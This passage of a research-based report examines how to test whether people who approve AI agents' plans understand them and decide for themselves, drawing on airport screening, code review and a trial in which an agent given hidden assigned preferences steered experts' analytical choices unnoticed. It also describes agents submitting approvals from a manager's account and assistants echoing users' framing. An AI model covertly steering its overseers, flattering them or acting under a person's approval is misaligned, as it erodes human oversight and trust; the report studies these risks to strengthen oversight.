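times as likely to come from a faulty request as from a sound one. If one request in 100 is faulty and both mistakes cost the same, the evidence has to be 99 times as likely to come from a faulty one. But if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the rarity and the cost cancel out, and the approver should reject anything that looks even slightly more like a faulty request. Deleting forty paying customers' data surely costs more than 99 times the few minutes it takes to recheck a sound plan. An approver who responds only to the rarity of faults will therefore approve too much.

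Nearly all of this evidence comes from people searching images, whereas commands and plans have to be read and interpreted. But the results for agents also fit the pattern that people miss more faults when faults are rare. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, and people caught 45 per cent of those. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that appeared once in a session. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to rarity. Rarity may also explain part of the decline within Anthropic's sessions, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another.

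A test in which half the plans are faulty will therefore overstate how many faults approvers catch in ordinary work. How often each kind of fault appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent. Approvers who often see faulty deletions may still miss an attempt to send data outside the company if it happens only once a year.

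### What planted faults teach people

Planting faults also makes approvers encounter them more often, which can improve performance. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners searched several sets of images with few banned objects and one set with many. They were better at finding the objects in the set with many, and the improvement lasted when the objects became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in another study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones. The bursts also increased false alarms.

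Planting faults may mainly help approvers spot the kinds of fault that are planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T or an O among other letters, with extra trials in which one of the two was much more common than the other. In one experiment, students found 79 per cent of the commonly planted letter, up from 71 per cent without the extra trials. For the other letter, the rate rose from 67 to 70 per cent, which could be chance. Plans can have many kinds of fault, so a company that plants only excessive deletions may not make its approvers much better at spotting the others.

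To measure how approvers normally perform, an assessor should therefore plant few faults and hold feedback until the end. For training, Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, particularly after a miss. Confirming every correct approval as well would be a mistake, because Caruso and colleagues found that people's thresholds rose more when they received feedback after every decision. Most of that feedback is confirmation that there was nothing to find.

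### Threat images at airports

Airports have used planted faults for decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image. Agent software likewise needs to show the user the real prompt that the planted one replaced, because the real prompt still needs a decision.

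Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The machines added a threat to 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many threats a screener must see before the score is reliable, meaning that differences between screeners' scores come mostly from real differences in skill. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

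*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This formula fitted the airport's data well. Averaged over the four years, it took 125 threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. The formula gives a single threat a reliability of about 0.02. If approvers differ about as much as screeners do, one planted fault per person is almost useless for identifying who is careful, even when the average across a thousand people is precise.

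Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who detected more projected threats were more likely to pass these tests, so the scores are useful. But screeners found a larger share of projected threats than of real items. A catch rate for planted faults may likewise overstate the share of real faults that approvers catch, although it can still show whether one group of approvers does better than another.

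The airport had no usable false alarm rate because the system recorded only the total number of rejections, and screeners reject many ordinary bags for good reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid. Agent logs have the same problem. Buser and colleagues point out that an airport could insert complete images of harmless bags. The equivalent for agents is to mix in requests that the assessor has checked.

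Scores at the airport rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the stored pictures, although the airport replaced at least 10 per cent of them each year. Anthropic dealt with this problem when it tested its automated check. The safety company Apollo Research gave Anthropic some successful attacks to use in improving the check, then tested the improved version on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. A company that trains its approvers on planted faults should likewise keep some unseen for testing.

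### Rejections for the wrong reason

Projected threats sometimes look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. They judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others were in unrealistic hiding places. A screener who learns to look for such flaws will score well but may still miss a real bomb.

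If every real prompt in a session concerns a website's layout and the planted one would delete a database, the approver may reject it because it is out of place. In a real incident, the dangerous command might fit the task. Planted text should therefore match the agent's usual style and suit the task.

An approver may reject a plan with a realistic planted fault for an unrelated reason. For example, she might reject the faulty clean-up plan because she wants a different file format for the export, and this would still count as a catch. Her rejection shows that she understood the danger only if her reason was something like "this deletes accounts that programs still use". Evans and colleagues used a similar safeguard by having radiologists mark where on the image they saw a lesion.

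Suppose approvers reject 40 of 100 plans that each contain a planted fault. In 25 cases they name the fault, in 10 they give some other reason, and in five they give none. The catch rate is 40 per cent, but the assessor should report alongside it that approvers rejected only 25 per cent of the plans for the right reason. Approvers should write their reason without returning to the plan. Otherwise, an approver who rejected it on a vague feeling may look again, find the fault and describe it as if they had already seen it.

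A correct reason for rejecting a plan shows only that the approver understood the planted fault. Approving the plan is weak evidence of misunderstanding until the assessor asks why, because the approver may have noticed the fault and accepted the risk.

### Treating the approvers fairly

A test with planted faults involves some deception, so the people tested should agree to it in general terms beforehand. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues gave written consent, and the hospital's ethics board approved the study. The researchers gave the inserted cases fictitious names and blocked them from any official interpretation. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report then learned that the case was part of the study. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case before that, so people can consent to such a test and still not recognise the planted cases.

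A company can tell its approvers that some requests will be tests without saying which. Someone who knows about the test has to be on call to keep it from setting off a real emergency, because an approver who sees a plan to delete customer data may phone the security team or shut down a server. Approvers also need to know that the assessor wrote the fault, or they may come to distrust an agent that did nothing wrong.

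Planted faults can also make people less careful. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projected threat. Similarly, an approver who has just passed a test may relax when the real prompt appears, and one who expects tests may approve a suspicious command because they think it is probably a drill. The company should tell approvers to treat every request as real and never reveal that a request is a test before they have decided.

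The results can affect people's jobs. Under European Union rules, airport screeners who fall below a minimum score must take further training. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that at many airports they must also pass a test before returning to screening. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. At their airport, reaching that level took more than 200 threats per screener on average, and few approvers will see that many planted faults. A company should therefore use the results to judge its prompts, its workload and its approvers as a group, not to discipline someone for missing one or two faults.

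## What code reviewers understand when they approve a change

Programmers were approving each other's work through code review long before AI agents existed. A colleague reads a proposed change to a product's code and approves it before it is added. The engineer Fagan formalised the practice in 1976, and it is now the longest-studied case of professionals approving someone else's technical work.

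On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, a proposed change is called a "pull request" and includes a written description and a list of the lines the author wants to add or remove. Automated tests usually run on the new version. The reviewer can comment on particular lines, request changes or approve, and someone then merges the change into the main version of the code. GitHub records the approving account, the approved version and the time, but this record, like an agent's log, doesn't show what the reviewer understood.

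### Understanding as the main difficulty

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The interviewees' main difficulty was understanding the change, especially the reason for it.

Forty-four per cent of the programmers gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code, and they thought it required more understanding than any other aim of review. Yet only 78 of the 570 comments (14 per cent) were about defects. Of those, 65 concerned logical errors, mostly simple ones, and five concerned security. Another 29 per cent of the comments suggested tidier or more readable code. Nobody knew how many defects the changes contained, so there may have been few to find. But some interviewees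 complained that reviewers looked for easy mistakes, and one had seen people comment on formatting while missing security problems.

Knowing the code beforehand seems to help reviewers a lot. In the survey, 91 per cent said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82 per cent said people who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. These are opinions, but they fit the interviews, in which reviewers who were stuck ran the code, wrote to the author or talked to them in person.

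### How much of a change reviewers try to understand

Experienced reviewers don't always try to understand the whole change. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud during 25 reviews from their own work. Sometimes the reviewers aimed to understand the whole change. At other times they checked only the aspects they knew best, read only some sections, or settled for a superficial understanding and relied on other evidence. One said that for a really big change, "I trust in the CI", meaning the automated tests. An expert may approve a change after any of these kinds of review, and the record doesn't show which kind it was.

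Reviewers mostly read small changes, up to about 176 changed lines, from top to bottom. With larger ones, they picked out the difficult parts or divided the change into pieces. One reviewer who had read only part of a change explained that it was "impossible to fit [it] into my head". The study shows how reviewers cope with size but not how many defects they miss as a result, because the changes contained no planted defects.

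Eye-tracking experiments that Gonçalves and colleagues cite had similar results. Reviewers first scan the code for an overview, then return to particular parts, and they mostly follow the order in which the tool presents it.

### An experiment with two planted defects

The order in which files appear can affect what reviewers find. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change with two planted defects. One was a discount rule that left out level 2 customers, although a comment just above the code said they should get 10 per cent off. The other was a missing line that made the program double the shipping cost of orders to the UK. The researchers randomly chose which defect appeared in the first file and which in the last. They counted a defect as found only if the participant left a remark near it that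 clearly described it.

| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount rule was statistically significant. Afterwards, about three-quarters of participants thought the position of the defects had not affected them.

Thirty people found neither defect. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers excluded people who had left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. Among those who remained, neither time spent nor years of experience predicted whether they found either defect.

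Finding one defect was also a poor predictor of finding the other. Among people who saw the discount rule first, 15 of the 34 who found it also found the shipping error (44 per cent), compared with 9 of the 22 who missed it (41 per cent). The gap was wider in the other group (42 and 29 per cent), but the numbers are small. A single planted defect would therefore have done little to identify the careful reviewers, as with single threat images at airports.

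### Whether review records predict later defects

Companies cannot plant defects in every change, so they often count comments or measure how long reviews take. A study by McIntosh and colleagues linked measures of this kind to the defects users later reported. It considered coverage, the share of changes that anyone reviewed, and participation, which includes how much reviewers discussed a change.

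The link between code review and later defects did not hold up well. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalysed the original data on Qt, a large open-source project, and repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser. Statistical models without review measures fitted the number of later defects as well as models with them, or better. The apparent effect of review changed from one release to the next and depended on which other variables the researchers kept. Earlier defects and component size were much steadier predictors. McIntosh discussed the results with the team and agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

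Review activity depends on the code. Files with many past defects tended to have more changes that nobody discussed, and also had more defects later. An analyst who looked only at discussion and later defects might blame the lack of discussion for problems the files already had.

These results show that an organisation can't take the usual measures as evidence of effective review. They don't show that review is useless, because Chrome requires a review for every change and the data therefore contain little evidence about what would happen without one.

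| Measure | Does it track defects? | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per change | Only loosely. *First Come First Served* found fewer comments on later files, where reviewers also missed one of the two defects more often | Most comments concern other things, and AI reviewers now write many of them |
| Time spent reviewing | It did not predict who found the planted defects | Slow reading may mean confusion |
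| Lines per hour | Krutauz and colleagues found no stable link for reviews faster than 200 lines an hour | Somebody who knows the code well can be quick |
| Time from proposal to approval | No stable link | It includes time in a queue |
| Approval without discussion | No direct link | The change may be sound, or people may have talked in person |

None of these measures tests whether reviewers understood the change they approved. A company that wants to predict where defects will appear would do better to look at where they appeared before, but that wouldn't measure reviewers' understanding either.

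### How much review agent-written changes receive

Agents now write many pull requests, and it is often unclear whether anybody has reviewed them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. Of those with a recorded review, 59 per cent were reviewed only by AI systems. People took part in reviewing about 16 per cent of all the pull requests.

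Those figures partly reflect which projects use agents. Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects and found no gap in human involvement. The second and third rows below are derived from their published counts.

| Within the same projects | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Had a recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
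| Only people reviewed it | 6% | 17% |
| Human comments that were not commands to an AI or other software | 66% | 94% |

People were about equally likely to take part in both kinds of review, but they did different things in each. About a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed test. Another 66 per cent included remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so less than 66 per cent of the comments assessed the code.

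Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards the 14 per cent that is normal for human-written changes. However, for 40 per cent of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the one who had told the agent to write it. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

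Studies disagree about whether projects accept agents' changes more or less often than people's. Rejections don't show much about what reviewers understood either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which most rejected agent pull requests closed without a comment on any line of code.

A rise in review comments doesn't show that the people approving changes understand them better. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16 per cent of the company's pull requests used to get substantive review comments, and that 54 per cent do now that AI reviewers check nearly all of them. A person still has to approve each change, and the extra comments may help that person.

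### Whether reviewers are becoming less careful

People who review many agent-written changes become more likely to approve them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes over seven months in 2025. The overall share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37 per cent in the later half. Between the first and last tenths, it rose from 28 to 42 per cent, while comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

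The median time between proposing a change and reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the changes were mostly waiting in a queue, so the increase probably doesn't show that reviewers were becoming more thorough.

They consider habituation the most likely explanation. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. This last finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because better code from agents would have the same effect by giving reviewers fewer faults to comment on and more reason to approve. The study did not measure whether the code improved.

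Other evidence suggests that agents' code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could come from careful reviewers or from code that needed more fixing.

### Approvals that an agent submitted

Sometimes an approval record doesn't even show that a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, GitHub required an approval from someone other than the author before any change could join the main version of the product. All 263 changes that people or coding agents merged in the following two weeks had one. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted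 from Manji's account.

Manji made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which. GitHub listed them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. An auditor would therefore have seen a perfect approval record and been unable to tell, for 27 per cent of the changes, whether a person had looked at them.

Manji also asked the company's other two engineers how they reviewed changes. They rated, out of 5, the statement that they had read and understood every changed line of agents' work. One gave it a 3 and the other a 4. The first engineer had AI agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided. This can be sensible, but a reviewer who checks only what the agents found may miss what they overlooked. The ratings are weak evidence because they come from two employees answering their manager, and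 consent research suggests that such self-ratings predict test scores poorly.

Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested the change against something outside the proposed code, such as real data. In one case, the automated tests had passed, but a test failed three of the five times an engineer ran it. Reading the code alone mostly confirmed what the automated tests had already shown.

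### Understanding code that an agent wrote

A person can accept AI-written code without having made most of the choices in it, so they may know exactly what they asked for but very little about the code they received. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to identify the decisions in each. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, such as which files to change and what code to write.

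In a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, reported in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), some said they spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to understand code they hadn't written. Programmers make similar complaints in the blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues collected. They write that reviewers have to work out the reasons for a piece of code themselves, because no person ever had those reasons in mind. They also warn that tidy, professional-looking code makes reviewers less suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues treat these claims as hypotheses for others to test.

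An assessor can test understanding of code more easily than understanding of most plans, because running the code shows whether an answer is correct. Suppose an agent wrote the discount rule from the experiment above. The assessor could ask the person who accepted it, "What discount does a level 2 customer get?" and compare the reply with what the program does. Someone who answers "10 per cent" has probably read the comment and assumed that the code follows it.

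### What carries over to agent plans

The main lesson for agent plans is that a company should choose approvers who know the systems a plan affects, or give its approvers time to ask someone who does. For the account clean-up, that person could be an engineer who has worked on the billing system.

The effect of file order may also apply to plans, since people have to read through a long plan too. An assessor could test this by planting the same fault in either an early or a late step. The existing result comes from only one of two defects in code, so it is too weak to predict the effect in plans.

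Code reviewers can run a change before approving it and see what it does, which people approving an agent's plan often can't do. The plan's effects haven't happened yet, and the agent may not have written the commands that will cause them. The approver needs a dry run or a copy of the system to get comparable evidence.

Passing tests can also give reviewers false reassurance. Suppose the clean-up were a program under review, with tests for one active account and one abandoned account. Both tests would pass, but neither would cover an account that connects every night without a login. Comparing a dry run with the billing records is more likely to reveal the problem.

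Reviewers also get more than one chance to catch a mistake. They can leave a question open until the next version. If a team discovers a bad change after merging it, they can usually restore the old code, although this won't bring back deleted data.

Approving with a condition is risky for both code changes and agent plans. One of Bashi AI's engineers approved two changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub counted both as full approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix. An approver who clicks "approve" on the clean-up plan and adds "as long as billing agrees" runs the same risk. It is safer to send the plan back, have the agent add the check as a step, and approve the new version.

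Finally, reviewers often divide the work. Gonçalves and colleagues found that some were content to understand part of a change if a colleague could examine the rest. This can work well for agent plans, but only if the reviewers' parts together cover the whole plan. A database engineer and the head of sales might each assume that the other has checked the customers. An assessor can detect such gaps by questioning them separately and checking whether at least one of them knew each fact on the answer key. If neither knew about the forty customers, the second approval added nothing on that point.

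## Testing whether the judgment is the approver's own

An approver can know all the relevant facts and still leave the decision to the agent. Suppose the agent has corrected the account clean-up so that it spares the forty paying customers and checks the export file before deleting anything. The manager must still choose whether to delete the other 1,160 accounts now, which removes personal data that a hacker might steal, or suspend them for a month first, which gives their owners time to object. The agent recommends deleting them now and explains why. The manager could answer every comprehension question correctly, correctly find no fault in the plan, and click "approve". But if she would have approved a suspension just as readily had the agent recommended it, she has not really made the choice herself.

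### Overreliance and deference

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, so assessors can measure it only where there is a right answer. Deference means adopting the agent's preference where more than one choice is defensible. Neither deleting nor suspending the accounts is a mistake, so an assessor can't tell from one approval whether the approver deferred. The assessor has to find out whether approvers would have chosen differently if the agent had favoured the other option. Planting faults or reviewing approvals only for errors can't show this.

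Most earlier research concerns overreliance. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied **automation bias**, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. They distinguished errors of omission (missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it) from errors of commission (following the aid's wrong advice despite evidence against it). In a simulated flight task, people with a mostly reliable aid were more likely than people without one to miss the events it failed to report.

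Skill doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers are too few to show that experts are more vulnerable than others, but the result is a reason not to assume they are safe.

A test of deference also needs a comparison group, because it is easy to blame automation for changes that have other causes. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews by 228 developers on projects without agents changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development.

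### A trial with fifty analysts

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of deference. The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each analysed data with Claude Code for about an hour and then made a recommendation.

The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or stop it. The board required a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent but had not said how to measure productivity, so the analysts had to make four decisions before they could answer. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options.

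| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels, adjusting for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Those that enrolled | The full membership |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |

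Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Together, reasonable choices could therefore put the service on either side of the board's threshold.

For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The researchers gave the agent this preference in hidden instructions, where they also told it to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted the preference. Participants did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

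On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would match it half the time, whatever their own tastes, because the coin is as likely to land on their preferred option as on the other. Herdağdelen and colleagues' main measure is how much likelier participants were to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent opposed it. If *F* is the share of decisions that follow the agent, and the coin falls each way equally often, that difference is

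2*F* − 1 = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72,

or 72 percentage points. This is a better guide than the 86 per cent to how many decisions depended on the coin. Participants went against the agent in 14 per cent of decisions. If nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, roughly another 14 per cent matched the agent by luck, and the coin settled the remaining 72 per cent.

When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched in 60 per cent of cases. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed, which implies that only about 7 per cent switched when it agreed. The switching rate is less precise than the main result because it comes from fewer decisions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77 per cent of the 200 decisions, so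 participants could have taken a side first in at most 46.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. Its assigned preference raised the probability of a matching recommendation by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), but a difference this large could fairly easily arise by chance. The researchers also tested whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, with even weaker support (p = 0.110).

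The agent may still have shaped the recommendations through the earlier decisions. Among participants who recommended either extending or stopping the service, the agent's four assigned preferences alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and the sample is small. But it suggests that asking a person to approve only the final recommendation may come too late, because earlier choices have already narrowed the answer.

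The agent did all this without deceiving anyone about the data. It argued for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. In 39 per cent of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked for alternatives.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they would have passed a quiz on what the analysis did. Fifty-two per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

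These answers can be honest, since an analyst asked "Why did you use yield per hectare?" can truthfully reply with an argument that came from the agent. But the reply looks the same whether the analyst weighed the argument or merely repeated it. Confidence didn't distinguish the two either. KIberblick reports that participants who always followed the agent were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else, and that nobody suspected the agent's preferences were assigned.

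People had trouble recognising what influenced them long before AI agents existed. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses and asked estate agents and students to value the houses. The listing price swayed both groups about equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgment.

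People can also misjudge how well they understand something. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the **illusion of explanatory depth**. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain in detail how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying, because they had mistaken familiarity with a device for an ability to explain it. An approver who has just read a fluent argument for deleting the accounts may make the same mistake, much as patients overrate their grasp of consent forms, and seeing the agent's trace can add to this false confidence. But the illusion concerns how well people think they understand something, so it doesn't explain why the analysts left the agent out of their explanations.

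A transcript can't establish whether the judgment was the user's own, because it doesn't show what the user would have typed if the agent had argued for something else. Anthropic relied on a model's reading of transcripts to estimate who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions. If the agent argues for yield per hectare and the user replies, "Yes, let's use that," the model might reasonably attribute the decision to the user, who had the final word. But the user might also have agreed to the other measure if the agent had argued for it.

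### How far the result extends

The trial is strong evidence that an agent can determine experts' choices in the conditions the researchers created, because the effect on the four analytical decisions is much too large to be chance. It is less certain how large the effect would be in ordinary work.

The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and the data were synthetic. An agricultural economist with ten years at the cooperative would probably have had firmer views on how to measure productivity. Nearly a third of participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference between groups.

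The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This makes it less certain that they chose their measures before seeing any results, though it doesn't undermine the coin flips. A different choice of measure probably wouldn't create or remove a 72-point effect, but it could change the effect on the recommendation, which is already uncertain.

The agent also had instructions to take a side, which most agents don't. But an agent without such instructions still favours some options. When the researchers ran one on the same task, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. A company that uses such an agent may therefore get the same choice from every team and mistake this for independent agreement.

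Even an agent's usual preference may depend on how someone describes the task. In an experiment with the model GLM-5.2, *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents' conclusions differed by 88 percentage points depending on whether the framing of a health analysis fitted prior expectations. Stating exactly which effect to estimate reduced the gap to 72 points, and also identifying which measurements came after the exposure reduced it to 54. A manager also leaves the agent less to decide when she tells it at the start that former customers must have a chance to object. If she later approves a suspension without comment, she may not be deferring to anyone, because she made the judgment before the agent wrote the plan.

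### When following the agent is reasonable

Following a good argument is often sensible. An analyst with no opinion on how to weight farms has little reason to reject a sound case for weighting them equally, and both options were defensible. The agent may also have helped with the rest of the work. Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI, and six of them (55 per cent) produced analyses with serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of the analyses done with the agent. The median time was also shorter with the agent, at 65 minutes instead of 90. The analysts picked their own group, and the group without AI was small, so the agent may not account for all of the difference. Still, a manager who banned agents because of the trial might get more independent work with more mistakes in it.

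The agent could argue just as effectively for the other option. If an analyst would have accepted either argument, the board can't learn from her acceptance which option suits the cooperative. That doesn't matter for choices nobody minds leaving to the agent, such as the format of an export file. But a company that asks its head of sales to approve the clean-up presumably wants to know how much the goodwill of former customers matters, and it won't learn this from someone who just repeats the agent's preference.

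Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants "were persuaded or went along". A persuaded approver accepts the option because of the argument, so changing the argument should affect the decision. An assessor can test this by having the agent give reasons to half of the approvers and only state its preference to the rest. If both groups follow the agent equally often, the reasons probably had little effect on their decisions. If the first group follows more often, the reasons had some effect, though a long and confident text can impress people who haven't understood it. A third group could receive an equally long but plainly weak argument to test whether length alone sways them.

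The assessor can also ask about a case where the agent's reason no longer applies. Suppose the manager approved immediate deletion based on the agent's argument that it reduces the data a hacker could steal. Before the agent starts, the assessor asks what she would do if the company had already stripped all personal details from those accounts. If the agent's argument persuaded her, she should at least reconsider. If she sticks to deletion and can't say why, she was probably going along with the agent.

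People can also agree with a choice but not with the reasons given for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an online study in which each participant compared three AI advisers built from their own values. One adviser matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons behind it, another matched only the decision, and the third only the reasons. For eight everyday dilemmas, participants said which adviser they would consult, let draft a message or allow to act for them. An assessor could adapt this by having the agent recommend an approver's preferred option for a reason the approver would reject, such as "former customers' complaints don't matter". An approver who accepts the plan but objects to the reason has read it critically. Silence is harder to interpret, because some people don't bother to correct an agent that has reached the right answer.

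### Running the test in a company

An assessor needs a set of real decisions, each with two options that the company could accept. Two qualified people should review each pair separately and discard any in which they think one option is wrong, since those would measure overreliance. A coin flip sets which option the agent favours for each approver and decision. The assessor should read the agent's messages to check that it made an honest case for the assigned option. If the agent changed sides because of the data, the assessor should still include the decision in the main comparison under its original assignment. Dropping such cases could remove more from one side than the other and bias the comparison.

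Before the agent gives its recommendation, the approver writes down which option they prefer, or "no view yet". The agent must not see this note. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) warns that assistants can adopt a user's framing of a question and play down inconvenient evidence. If the agent knew the manager preferred suspension, it might argue for it half-heartedly or too eagerly, and the assessor would no longer be testing the assigned preference alone.

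Writing down a view may make people more likely to stick to it, so the assessor should ask only a random half of the approvers to do so. Views can also change without an agent's influence. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, found that scientists' ratings of the same idea drifted over time. The assessor therefore has to compare how often approvers switch after disagreement and after agreement, as the trial did, instead of attributing every change of mind to the agent.

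After deciding, the approver answers two questions in writing without the agent's help: "Why did you choose this?" and "What is the strongest objection to it?" Two people then mark the answers separately, checking the transcript for reasons the agent had already given. For the clean-up, "It leaves less data for a hacker to steal" would earn no credit for independence if the agent had already given that reason. The manager would earn credit for "Several customers came back last year after three years away, and we'd have lost their history", because it draws on something the manager knows about the business.

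The reasons are supporting evidence but make a poor pass mark. People can invent a reason after deciding, and someone who thought hard may conclude that the agent covered everything. An agent that presents both sides well also leaves the approver less to add. The assessor should therefore compare the answers with those of approvers whose agent argued the other way. If both groups mention the hacker equally often, an approver mentioning it is poor evidence that the point came from the agent.

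Suppose 40 approvers each make five such decisions, and the agent favours each option 100 times. Approvers choose the more drastic option 70 times when the agent favours it and 40 times when the agent favours the cautious one. The agent's preference therefore shifted approvers' choices by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way if the decisions are independent. Decisions by the same person usually aren't independent, so the real margin is probably wider.

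The test works much less well for judging individuals. Someone who ignores the agent has a one in 16 chance of matching it on four decisions out of four. The chance of matching it on at least nine out of ten by luck is only about 1 per cent, but we would expect one such person among a hundred independent approvers. Even when a run of matches isn't due to luck, it may come from good arguments. The company should use the results to find the kinds of decision that its approvers leave to the agent.

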